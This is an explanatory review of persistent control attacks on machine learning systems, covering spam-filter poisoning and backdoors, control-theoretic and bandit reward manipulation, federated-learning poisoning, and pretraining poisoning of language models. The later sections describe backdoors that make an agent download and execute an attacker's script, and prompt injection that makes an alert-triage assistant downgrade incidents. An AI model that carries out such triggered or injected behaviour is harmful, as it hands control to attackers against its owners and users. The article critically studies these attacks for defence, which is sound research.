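# Persistent control attacks on machine learning systems and their detection

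## What is an attacker after who wants control rather than disruption?

A persistent control attack makes a machine learning system do something the attacker has chosen, for as long as the attacker can sustain it, while the system keeps working for the people who run it. Spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models are all possible targets. These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

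A machine learning model is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of numbers, its weights. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. In deployment, the model applies them to new inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by which of these two stages they target. Many systems alternate between the stages. A mail filter, for example, may retrain every week on newly arrived mail. A language model can also serve as an agent, taking actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. The owner of a system is the person or organisation that runs it and has the right to decide what it does. Owners often did not build the model, and many have never seen its training data.

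### Two attacks on a mail filter

A company's spam filter may learn from the mail its staff receive, and one kind of attacker wants to ruin that filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes such an attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in good mail. The attacker only needs to be able to send messages that the filter's owner will later use for training, correctly labelled as spam. The attack messages contained a great many ordinary words, so after retraining the filter counted ordinary words as evidence of spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail as spam or "unsure".

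An attacker who wants disruption aims to make the system fail or perform badly, no matter how. A spammer can profit from this, because users who keep losing good mail to a spam filter will switch it off and then see all the spam. But the system's owner soon knows that something is wrong, and every other spammer benefits equally.

A second attacker wants the filter to keep working but let one sender's mail through. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) built such a filter in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, acting as a supplier who trains it for a small business. They added a fixed piece of text to a tenth of the spam in the training set and relabelled those messages as good mail. The resulting filter classified 97.9% of clean test mail correctly, against 97.4% for a filter trained without the tampering, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. It let through all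 the spam carrying the added text, while the untampered filter let through 12%. With a different text, the tampered filter let through 99.4% and the untampered one 24.5%. The study is small, with about 5,000 usable emails and a type of neural network older than today's language models, but it is fairly clear from the results that a filter can do well on clean test mail and still let the attacker's spam through.

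Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, and the input pattern or circumstance that activates it is called the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, here 100% and 99.4%. An owner who tests the filter on ordinary mail learns nothing about the backdoor, because that mail does not contain the trigger. If only one sender knows the trigger, only that sender can use it to get mail past the filter.

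Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, use the Performance Drop Ratio to measure how well an attacker has kept the rest of the system intact. The ratio is the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. (Poisoning means placing chosen material in a system's training data.) A ratio of 1 means no visible loss, and the backdoored mail filter's ratio for accuracy is about 1.005. Suciu and colleagues add that an attacker has less room when the clean model makes few errors, since a smaller drop then arouses suspicion.

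The field's usual terms, availability and integrity, do not quite match the distinction between disruption and control. Vassilev and colleagues separate availability breakdowns, which deny users reliable access to a system's services, from integrity violations, which make the system's predictions serve the attacker. Nelson and colleagues use the words differently, calling spam that gets through a filter an integrity violation and good mail that the filter blocks an availability violation. Yet one of their availability attacks is a case of control, because the filter learns to block particular messages and otherwise works normally. They imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from receiving a rival's bid, and who sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably contain. In tests on 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the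 filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

The same paper tests a defence that retrains the filter with and without each suspicious message and discards messages that do clear harm. It caught every message in the disruptive attack and wrongly flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. It could not tell the contractor's messages from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter treats a future email, and the data used to measure harm does not include that email. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary, but a larger test set would not solve this problem unless it happened to contain something like the rival's bid.

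### Three conditions for persistent control

Control is the attacker's ability to make the system behave as they choose. It is persistent, in the sense used here, only if the attacker chose the behaviour, something in the system stores the means of producing it, and the owner does not notice. The mail filter example shows what the attacker loses when any of these conditions is missing.

Take away the chosen outcome, and suppose that an attacker has made the filter slightly worse at everything. The damage sits in the weights and nobody has noticed it, but the attacker's next message has no better chance than anyone else's spam. (For systems that keep learning, theorists make this condition exact by counting how often the learner takes the attacker's preferred action.)

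An attacker who stores nothing in the filter is left with adversarial inputs, which are messages altered so that the existing filter misjudges them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites results in which a fairly small number of added words let through around half of the spam currently blocked. This attack doesn't change the filter, so it depends on existing weaknesses that the next retraining may remove. From outside, it can look just like a backdoor, since both attackers add text to their mail. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's experiment separates the two effects. About 6% of unaltered spam got past their clean filter, and the first added text raised that to 12%, a weak adversarial effect. The rise from 12% to 100% came from what the tampering had stored in the weights.

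The same distinction applies to prompt injection, in which a language model follows text as an instruction when it should only process it. If the company replaced its filter with an agent that reads and sorts the mail, an email could contain instructions that make the agent deliver it, but the effect might end with the session. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an analysis of prompt injection as a form of malware, uses "persistence" only for instructions that survive across sessions, so that the attacker does not have to inject them again each time. Instructions in documents, emails or calendar entries take effect again only if the application happens to retrieve them. Persistence is stronger when the instructions are in the application's own long-term memory. The weights do not change in either case, so "stored in the system" has to include whatever the system reads from as well as what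 it has learned.

Concealment is the most debatable condition, because control can exist for a while in plain view. An attacker with access to the filter's settings could add an address to the list of approved senders. This would produce the outcome the attacker chose, and the list would preserve it, but an administrator who reads the list can delete the entry in a minute. If the list has several thousand entries and nobody reads it, the same entry may last for years. How well an attacker has hidden something therefore depends on where the owner looks. Concealment belongs in the definition because an owner who finds the control can usually start to undo it.

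### How much of the machine does an attacker need?

In conventional computer security, attackers most want arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on someone else's machine. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) places this at the strong end of what it calls a spectrum of control, since it lets an attacker manipulate every part of the system. But the paper argues that an attacker who only wants a machine learning program to give wrong answers often needs much less control. A flaw that lets the attacker alter some data in memory, or one that makes a calculation lose precision, may be enough. Such weaker attacks may even be preferable, because they can stay hidden and get past defences built to stop intruders.

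To find such flaws, the team adapted fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. They modified the programs so that a wrong answer also registered as a crash. They found seven bugs in open-source software, six of them exploitable. The most revealing was in Malheur, a tool that groups malware samples by their behaviour. Malheur first converts the reports on all samples into a table of numbers, the feature matrix, and then compares the entries. One crafted file could overwrite parts of that table, including entries for samples that other people had submitted. The bug did not let an attacker run code, but it did let them influence which samples Malheur grouped together. The researchers had to switch off a standard memory protection for the demonstration, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get around it.

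Bugs that allowed code execution or crashes received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Those that only corrupted results, including the Malheur bug, received none, and developers marked many of them as not worth fixing. These few cases from 2016 are weak evidence about current practice, but they show that a flaw can greatly affect a model's output and still hardly be treated as a security problem.

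An attack's position on this spectrum does not determine whether the attacker's control lasts. Data corrupted in memory disappears when the program stops. But if a crafted file triggers a similarly modest flaw during training, the program writes the effects into the model, where they remain after the file is gone. The sender who wants a private way past the mail filter may therefore gain more from brief, limited influence over training than from an hour of full control of the mail server.

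A penetration test is an authorised attack that shows an owner what a real attacker could do. Testers traditionally prove success by what they have seized, such as a password, a database or a server. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose counting a test as successful when the tester, with realistic means, gets the learned part of the system to violate one of the purposes for which the owner runs it. In their example, an attacker plants text where an assistant that ranks security alerts will retrieve it. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident and no human analyst hears of it, although every server and account remains intact. Seizing a resource is still one route to such a result, but an ordinary model error does not count as success because no attacker caused it. Since model behaviour varies from run to run,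 testers should report how often the attack works.

This criterion fits control attacks better than the older one, but it depends heavily on how the owner states the system's purpose. If the stated objective is that the filter classify 97% of mail correctly, the backdoored filter meets it. The filter fails only if the owner has also specified that no sender may secure delivery by adding something to a message. The criterion requires specific objectives, fixed before testing begins, but an owner who cannot guess what the attacker wants will find it hard to supply the right one. It also treats a single successful injection and a lasting backdoor alike, and it is supported by a worked example rather than a trial on real systems.

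### What the attacker knows and where the attacker stands

Studies of attacks often assume either an attacker who knows everything about the model (a white-box attack) or one who knows next to nothing (black-box). Suciu and colleagues object that real attackers mostly fall in between. A commercial malware detector may have a publicly known design, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret measurements of each file. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions, here applied to the mail filter:

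- Features: which properties of a message does the attacker know the filter to use? The words may be obvious, a secret reputation score for the sender less so.
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the learning method, and the values it has arrived at?
- Instances: how much of the training mail does the attacker have, or could they collect something similar?
- Leverage: which of those properties can the attacker change? They can write any text they like but may be unable to alter the sender's reputation.

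Features, algorithm and instances describe what an attacker knows, and leverage describes what the attacker can do. An attacker who knows too little about a system can build a substitute model, develop the attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the real one. When Suciu and colleagues set realistic limits on all four dimensions, an existing attack using adversarial inputs worked less well than earlier work had suggested. Their own poisoning attack remained practical against four applications, even though the attacker could not choose the labels on the poisoned examples. It is therefore hard to judge a claim that a system is open to control without knowing what kind of attacker the claim assumes.

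FAIL does not specify where in the system the attacker gets in. Vassilev and colleagues list capabilities such as control over training data, the model, source code and the inputs at deployment. The table below arranges these capabilities by their position in the system. One row covers federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a server that combines them into one shared model.

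| Position | What the attacker can change | What the owner normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples, sometimes also their labels, and through them the weights after the next training run | Plausible examples among thousands of others, and normal test accuracy if the attack is narrow |
| Model updates | The updates from those participants in federated learning whom the attacker runs or has taken over | Numerical updates and the combined model, without the data that produced them |
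| Weights | Potentially any behaviour of the model, including a backdoor; a supplier of ready-made models holds this position | A file of numbers and a good score on clean test data |
| Code and configuration | The learning algorithm, the libraries it relies on, the conversion of inputs into numbers, thresholds and lists of exceptions | Software that runs without errors, and a history of changes if someone keeps one and reads it |
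| Content read at run time | Messages, documents, web pages and tool outputs, and through them sometimes an agent's stored memory | The content itself if anyone opens it, and output that resembles ordinary work |

Some attacks need two positions. A backdoor planted through training data is useless until an input contains the trigger, so the supplier of the mail filter must also be able to send mail to it. One position can also give an attacker another. The attackers Nelson and colleagues studied could only send email to the company, which puts them in the last row of the table. But the company retrained its filter on incoming mail, so their emails became training data, which also puts them in the first row.

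## How can an attacker steer a system that keeps learning?

A spammer whose messages become training data every week can send a batch, see what gets through after the next retraining, and adjust the next batch. Engineers who design autopilots and heating systems face the same kind of problem. They act on a system repeatedly, observe its response, and try to bring it to a chosen state with little effort. Control theory is the mathematics of this problem. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) proposes it as a foundation for studying attacks on learning systems, with the learner as the system being controlled and the attacker as the controller.

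### The attacker's problem in symbols

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2, ..., up to a final step T, called the horizon. At each step the learner receives data and updates itself. Control theorists usually write x for the state, but in machine learning x normally stands for input data, so the table uses w for the state.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail filter |
|---|---|---|
| w(t) | State: what the learner carries over from one step to the next | The filter's weights or word scores |
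| u(t) | The attacker's input at step t | The messages the attacker sends that week |
| U(t) | The set of inputs open to the attacker | Any text, but perhaps no say over the labels |
| f | Dynamics: the learning rule, which produces the next state, w(t+1) = f(w(t), u(t)) | The weekly retraining |
| g(w(t), u(t)) | Running cost: the effort and visibility of step t | The number of messages and how odd they look |
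| G(w(T)) | Terminal cost: the distance between the final state and the attacker's goal | How far the filter is from letting the chosen email through |

The attacker looks for the inputs u(0), …, u(T−1) that make the total

G(w(T)) + Σ g(w(t), u(t)), summed over t = 0, …, T−1,

as small as possible, given the starting state w(0) and the permitted inputs.

The terminal cost encodes the attacker's goal. If the attacker needs one exact model, every other model has infinite cost. A milder version increases with the distance between the final model and the desired one. An attacker may instead care about a single future item, such as one email, and accept any model that classifies it as desired with enough confidence. Many models meet this condition, so the attacker can aim for whichever is easiest to reach. The running cost typically measures how far the attacker's data depart from the clean data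 the learner would otherwise have received. The attacker therefore weighs concealment against progress, and may accept a conspicuous step that brings the goal much closer.

Other attacks are special cases of this control problem. Poisoning a model that trains only once is a one-step control problem whose input is the whole training set. In an adversarial input attack, the state is the message the attacker alters, and the filter appears only in the terminal cost. A defender who adds corrective examples to the training data is also solving a control problem, but with a different goal.

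When a system never stops learning, its final state may matter less to the attacker than how long it does what the attacker wants. Zhu covers this case by dropping the terminal cost. For a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, he sets the running cost at u(t)² plus a penalty λ at each step where the learner doesn't choose the attacker's option.

Zhu acknowledges several limits of this approach. Writing an attack as a control problem does not provide an efficient way to solve it, because f is usually complex and highly nonlinear. Optimal control also assumes that the controller knows f. An outside attacker often knows only part of it, and must then plan for the worst case or learn f by probing the system. Costs are added up over the steps, but suspicion may not build that way. An administrator may ignore fifty odd messages and open an investigation at the fifty-first. The approach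 is also largely not game-theoretic, because f stays fixed throughout, whereas a real owner who becomes suspicious can change how the filter learns. As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting how far an attacker's inputs can move the learner.

### How long does a push last?

Consider a service that keeps a running estimate w of some quantity, such as the normal level of traffic on a network. It updates the estimate with each new observation x(t) by the rule

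w(t+1) = 0.99w(t) + 0.01x(t).

Clean observations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker adds 0.2 to each one, so u(t) = 0.2. On average, each update moves the estimate w 1% of the remaining distance toward 0.2, and after n updates w is 0.2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). That is 0.1 after 69 updates and 0.18 after 230.

A shift of 0.2 is hard to see in any single observation, because the natural spread is five times as large. But the estimator averages most of the noise away. Its own random fluctuation has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the attack moves it almost three standard deviations from its proper value. (A monitor that averages the observations can detect the shift in the same way, given time.)

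When the attacker stops, clean observations pull the estimate back to 0. Each update leaves 99% of the distortion in place, so the distortion halves about every 69 updates (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5) and falls to about 1% after 460. A learner that is slow to steer is also slow to recover, because the distortion fades at the same rate as it built up.

To keep w at 0.2, the attacker has to add 0.2 at every update, for a total of 0.2T over T updates. An attacker who needs the false value only at one moment, such as the hour in which the estimate sets an alarm threshold, can reach it with less effort than a constant push would take. If effort is the sum of the squared inputs, the plan that takes the least effort starts with tiny additions that double every 69 updates and end near 0.4. Its total effort is about 8. A constant push of 0.2 uses the same effort in 200 updates but brings the estimate only to 0.17.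 Zhu observes that attack data tend to have a peculiar structure over time, unlike independent random samples, and this rising pattern is an example.

The attacker can stop intervening if the owner stops updating the estimator while w is 0.2, because w then keeps that false value. The attacker could also stop if the false value prevented contrary observations from arriving. This doesn't happen here, because the estimator receives its observations regardless of w, but it can happen in systems whose current state determines what they observe next.

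### Making a learner choose one option

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and favours those that have given the highest rewards. Companies use such algorithms to choose news articles and advertisements, with clicks as the reward, and researchers have proposed them for assigning patients to treatments. The algorithm receives only the reward of the option it picks, so it has to try options that seem worse now and then, in case its estimates of them are wrong.

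*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who, in every round, sees which option the learner picked and what reward it earned, and may change the reward before the learner receives it. Large services make this possible because separate programs may pick the option, collect the reward and update the learner. The attacker chooses a target option, which is not the best one, and wants the learner to pick it in all but a share of the T rounds that shrinks toward zero as T grows. The measure of the attacker's effort is the sum of all the changes to the rewards. The attacker does not know the options' true average rewards.

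The obvious method, raising the target's rewards, requires constant tampering. If it works, the learner picks the target almost every time, and the attacker must raise the reward each time it does. The total amount of tampering therefore grows in proportion to T, as with the estimator.

Lowering the rewards of the other options requires far less manipulation. Suppose for now that the attacker knows the average rewards, and that the target's average is 0.1 below that of the best option. Whenever the learner picks the best option, the attacker subtracts a little more than 0.1 from the reward, so the target appears to be best. A good bandit algorithm tries inferior options only about log T times in T rounds, and the attacker has to act only in those rounds, which become rarer over time. The total amount subtracted is therefore on the order of the gap between the two averages multiplied by log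 T.

An attacker who does not know the gaps could subtract a fixed amount each time, but this fails if the amount is smaller than the largest gap. In the adaptive attack by Jun and colleagues, each time the learner picks an option other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring that option's running average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for uncertainty about the target's true average, and it shrinks as the learner picks the target more often.

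They prove that this works against two standard algorithms. The first, ε-greedy, picks at random in a share ε of rounds and otherwise picks the option with the best average so far. A common schedule makes ε proportional to 1/t in round t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is roughly the natural logarithm of T, the number of random picks also grows like log T. After the start, the learner picks the target in all the non-random rounds. The total amount by which the attacker alters the rewards has a leading term equal to the sum of the gaps times log T. The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each option a bonus that is larger the less often the learner has tried it. The total alteration again grows as log T, with a somewhat larger contribution from noise in the rewards. Going from ten thousand rounds to ten million raises log T by only 75%.

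In a simulation with two options, the learner using ε-greedy picked the inferior target in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it. UCB picked the target in 156 of ten million rounds without the attack and in all but two with it. Most of the total amount subtracted from UCB's rewards came near the beginning, when a few large subtractions sharply lowered the other option's average.

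The attacker never changes a reward for the target itself, so at least 9,994 of the 10,000 recorded rewards in the ε-greedy simulation were genuine. An owner who checked a random sample of the 10,000 would probably find nothing wrong, although a purpose-built statistical test can expose such attacks.

The learner's own choices also preserve the attack's effect. Suppose the attacker in this simulation leaves after 10,000 rounds. The learner can correct its low estimate of the better option only by picking it again, and with ε equal to 1/t, the expected number of such picks in the next 10,000 rounds is about 0.35. The distortion would probably far outlast the attack without further interference. An owner can shorten the distortion by letting the learner explore at a constant rate. The total manipulation the attacker needs then grows in proportion to T, and the learner would recover sooner after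 an attack, but the owner permanently gives up some reward because the learner keeps trying inferior options.

Jun and colleagues proved these results for simple learners and tested them in small simulations. They also assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from the reward. When the reward is a click or no click, the attacker cannot push it below zero. Jun and colleagues note that bounded rewards like this need a new analysis.

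### Learners designed for hostile conditions

The algorithms in that study assume that each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit algorithms don't need this assumption and guarantee reasonable results for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. Theorists in this area usually count losses rather than rewards, so lower is better. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) found that an attacker can use this guarantee against the learner, even though it might seem to make the algorithms harder to attack.

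The guarantee limits regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the single option that looks best in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if this difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, such as T^α with α between ½ and 1. For the classic algorithm Exp3, α is ½. The attacker sets the loss of every option except the target to the maximum of 1 and leaves the target's loss alone. The guarantee also covers the resulting environment, in which the target is best, so the learner can pick other options only rarely. The attacker needs to know α but not which algorithm the owner is running.

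This simple version works when the target's loss always stays some distance below the maximum, and it requires a total change to the losses of order T^α. If the target may itself have the maximum loss, the attacker must also lower that loss slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. This raises the total change to order T^((1+α)/2), which is T^¾ against Exp3. In both cases the change per round tends to zero, but the total is well above the logarithmic total for the simpler learners. Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm needs a total change of at least order T^α against some learner with that regret rate. They say attacks need less change when the learner has a better regret rate, because a more efficient learner settles on the apparent best option sooner.

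In the easier experiment, the target had a constant loss of 0.5 and the alternative a loss of 0. Exp3 picked the target in 1.5% of a million rounds without the attack and in 98.5% with it, and the attack changed the losses by an average of about 0.01 per round. When the target had the maximum loss in every round, a version of the attack still made Exp3 pick it 92.4% of the time, by changing the losses by 0.11 per round.

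They also tested ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that tolerates tampering up to a budget fixed in advance. With the largest of the three budgets they tried, the target's share in the easier experiment fell to 63.2%, and the attacker's cost per round rose to 0.37. But the share was still 98.3% with the smallest budget, the only one at which ExpRb keeps Exp3's regret rate.

Regret measures performance, and an attacker can control a system without reducing its performance. Ma and Zhou imagine two products that attract the same number of clicks. A fair recommender would show each half the time. If one seller gets the recommender to show only their product, the service loses no clicks and so has no regret, but the other seller gets no clicks. A defence that restores low regret can therefore stop disruption completely and still leave this seller in control.

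### Holding a shared model at a chosen accuracy

In federated learning, the server combines the participants' updates using an aggregation rule, such as plain averaging, and sends out the new model for the next round. An attacker who runs several participants receives the complete state of the model every round, which is more than most attackers see. The honest participants' updates counteract the attacker's, just as clean observations pulled the estimator back towards 0.

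Several recent attacks use this position to hold a model's accuracy at a chosen value. The usual motive in these papers is commercial. A company might want a rival's model to settle at 75% accuracy when it could have reached 84%, with a training curve that looks normal. The attacker chooses the model's overall accuracy but not which cases it gets wrong, so these attacks lie between disruption and control. They are relevant here mainly for their methods of keeping a model in a chosen state while others are trying to change it.

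*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents the Flexible Model Poisoning Attack (FMPA). To steer a shared model, the attacker first predicts what its next version would be without interference, using exponential smoothing, a standard way of forecasting a series from its own past. The attacker then alters a copy of the predicted model until it has the desired accuracy on data the attacker holds. The malicious participants send updates meant to make the combined result equal that copy. Because honest updates dilute theirs, the malicious participants have to enlarge the change, roughly fivefold if they make up a fifth of all participants.

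With 20% of participants malicious, Zhang and colleagues tried to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points. They tested each target against nine aggregation rules, most of which try to exclude or weaken suspicious updates. In 22 of the 27 combinations, the actual drop was within one point of the intended one, and the largest miss was 3.3 points. The version of the attack that aims for a specific drop omits a step that the disruptive version uses to keep malicious updates within the normal range, so its success against the defences has been shown by experiment but is not guaranteed. In separate tests, all the disruptive attacks, including their own, became weaker when the server picked participants at random each round, because the attacker could not take part consistently.

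*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Federated Learning Sliding Attack (FedSA), which relies on feedback rather than a forecast. A forecast can be wrong, and its errors may build up. FedSA uses sliding-mode control, a method engineers use for machines they cannot model exactly. Let e be the difference between the desired state and the current one, and define s = de/dt + k·e, where k is a positive constant. While s is zero, de/dt = −k·e, so the error shrinks exponentially at rate k. The controller must therefore bring s to zero and hold it there. It adds a push of fixed strength whose direction depends only on the sign of s, so it can correct disturbances without knowing their source.

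In FedSA, the desired state is a deliberately mediocre reference model, which the attacker can get by stopping training early. Changing a constant in the control rule shifts where the shared model settles, so the attacker can change the intended accuracy without preparing another reference model. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule and can estimate its effect from how the shared model changes between rounds.

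Pan and colleagues prove that the shared model converges to the chosen point if it responds smoothly to the malicious updates. Aggregation rules that discard suspicious updates may not meet this condition, because a tiny change can decide whether an update counts at all. For these rules, the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. With 50 participants, five of them malicious, the model missed each target accuracy by an average of between 1.62% and 7.41% of that target. The 7.41% miss was for a target of 50%, so it equals about 3.7 percentage points. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and a target of 60%, FedSA ended at 59.8% and FMPA at 53.2%, but FMPA had half as many malicious participants there as in its original tests.

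### Control by ranking

Both attacks depend on sending numbers of any size, which federated rank learning prevents. The server creates a network with random weights that never change, and each participant only ranks the network's connections by importance. The server adds up the rankings and keeps the top half of the connections in each layer. Every participant submits a complete ranking and nothing else, so nobody can gain influence by sending a larger update.

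*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack on this design called the Edge Control Attack, where an "edge" is a connection in the network. The malicious participants behave normally until the shared model first reaches the accuracy they want it to have, then save its ranking as their target. Each round of the attack then has two stages. First, the attackers estimate how the honest participants will vote, usually by assuming that little has changed since the previous round. They vote down the connections that honest votes would add to the saved model and vote up those that would drop out. Second, they arrange the rest of their ranking to widen the gap in votes between the connections just inside the selected half and those just outside, which makes it harder for honest votes to move any connection into or out of that half.

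The attack thus stops the model from improving past a point it would have reached anyway. The owner's chart shows accuracy rising as usual but leveling off early, which poor data or an unsuitable network could also cause.

In the main experiments, the server drew 25 of 1,000 participants in each round, 20% of all participants were malicious, and the attack ran for 500 rounds after the model reached the target accuracy. Chen and colleagues used seven datasets and nine aggregation rules. They measured control error as the distance between the final and intended accuracy, and report an average of 0.224 percentage points. This matches the average of their main results, which cover three image datasets, so it may not describe the other four. A cruder attack, which sends random rankings while accuracy is above the target and pauses when it falls below, had an error about 17 times as large. FedSA's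 error is a percentage of the target, so it is not directly comparable with these figures.

The cruder attack works only because the model recovers whenever the attackers pause. A widened gap may slow the recovery, but the attackers renew the gap every round, and the experiments do not establish how long it would last without them. If training ends during the attack, the model does not recover, and its owner is left with the accuracy the attackers chose.

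Leo Yu Zhang co-authored all three papers on federated attacks, so they are not three independent confirmations. The assumed share of malicious participants is a more serious weakness. Chen and colleagues defend 20% as a common assumption in earlier work and suggest that the malicious participants might be sleeper agents in a competitor's team. Pan and colleagues consider 10% realistic because one attacker can simulate many participants or use a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Neither paper gives a measured share from a real deployment.

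Whether an attacker could plausibly control 20% of the participants depends on who can join. In a consortium of ten hospitals or banks, 20% is two dishonest or compromised members, which is conceivable. In a service that trains on a million phones, it is 200,000 phones, and an attacker would need a very large botnet or a server that accepts fake accounts. The experiments with 1,000 participants and random selection resemble the phone service more than the consortium, so 20% would be harder to achieve in the setting they represent.

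Chen and colleagues also report that with only 1% malicious participants, the average error on CIFAR-10 rises to just 0.823 points. If this result holds up, the objection to the 20% is much weaker. But 1% of 1,000 is ten participants, and when the server draws 25 at random, about 78% of rounds will include none of them. It is hard to see how an attack that has to renew its control every round could work so well under those conditions, and the result needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

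## How little influence is enough to control a trained model?

Malicious participants in federated learning can adjust the shared model in every round. An attacker can't do this with most language models, because the developer trains the model once, largely on text from the public web, and then releases it. The attacker may have only one chance to influence the weights, and that influence may be very small.

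### A fixed number of documents

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Researchers studying attacks on pretraining used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents to attack them.

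Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as they increased model size. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so a model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise.

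The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The attack worked just as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's, a share about 20 times smaller.

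Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. In one, a 6.9-billion-weight model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and its success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples it was trained on and little on their share of the data. In another, the team fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

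A plausible reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger. In the running estimate of network traffic, every clean observation pulled the estimate back towards its proper value. A clean web page says nothing about what should follow a string that it doesn't contain, so it dilutes the poison without contradicting it. (The dilution isn't completely harmless to the attacker, since the German backdoor slowly weakened under further clean training.)

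For this attack, the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and only has to get 250 documents into its training data, about 420,000 tokens or the length of a few novels. Anyone can publish web pages, but a page only counts if the developer's crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, would cost only about $60. The method exploits the delay between when someone lists a web address in a dataset and when a developer downloads its contents. The estimate is for images, but large text collections also draw on pages that outsiders can edit.

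However, the behaviour planted in the 72 pretrained models was writing gibberish on cue, which lets an attacker interrupt a service but not get the model to do anything useful to them. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without post-training, and did not test whether it would survive that step. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result makes poisoning more plausible in general, but does not show that 250 documents can teach a large model to steal data.

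### Behaviour the attacker can direct

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares two authors with the earlier study. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, this one fixed command gives them arbitrary code execution, which attackers on conventional systems prize most.

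Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur on that company's machines without further action by the attacker. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

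| Poisoned documents | Rare string | Company file path |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% (0.6B), 0% (1.7B) | 0% (0.6B), 0% (1.7B), 0% (4B) |
| 2,500 | 0.1% (0.6B), 1.4% (4B) | 0% (0.6B), 0% (1.7B) |
| 50,000 | 0.6% (0.6B), 20.8% (1.7B), 0.8% (4B) | Not tested |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the text) | 2.1% (0.6B), 4.0% (1.7B), 10.5% (4B) | 13.1% (0.6B), 51.9% (1.7B), 92.7% (4B) |

None of the five models trained with 250 poisoned documents ever ran the command. These documents averaged around 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contain only about an eighth as much text. The fairer comparison is with the models trained on 2,500 poisoned documents, where the highest success rate was 1.4% of prompts, or 0.07% of single attempts. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, which the earlier study left out. Directed behaviour may therefore be harder to learn than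 gibberish, or it may be easier to lose. In either case, present evidence does not show that 250 documents are enough to control a model.

It is less clear how many documents are needed. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-weight model did far better than the 4-billion one, and better than it did in any of the three runs with ten times as many documents. Every result above the bottom row comes from a single run, and the three runs behind the 4.0% ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, so differences of this size may be due to chance. These experiments neither confirm nor refute the idea that directed behaviour takes a constant number of documents.

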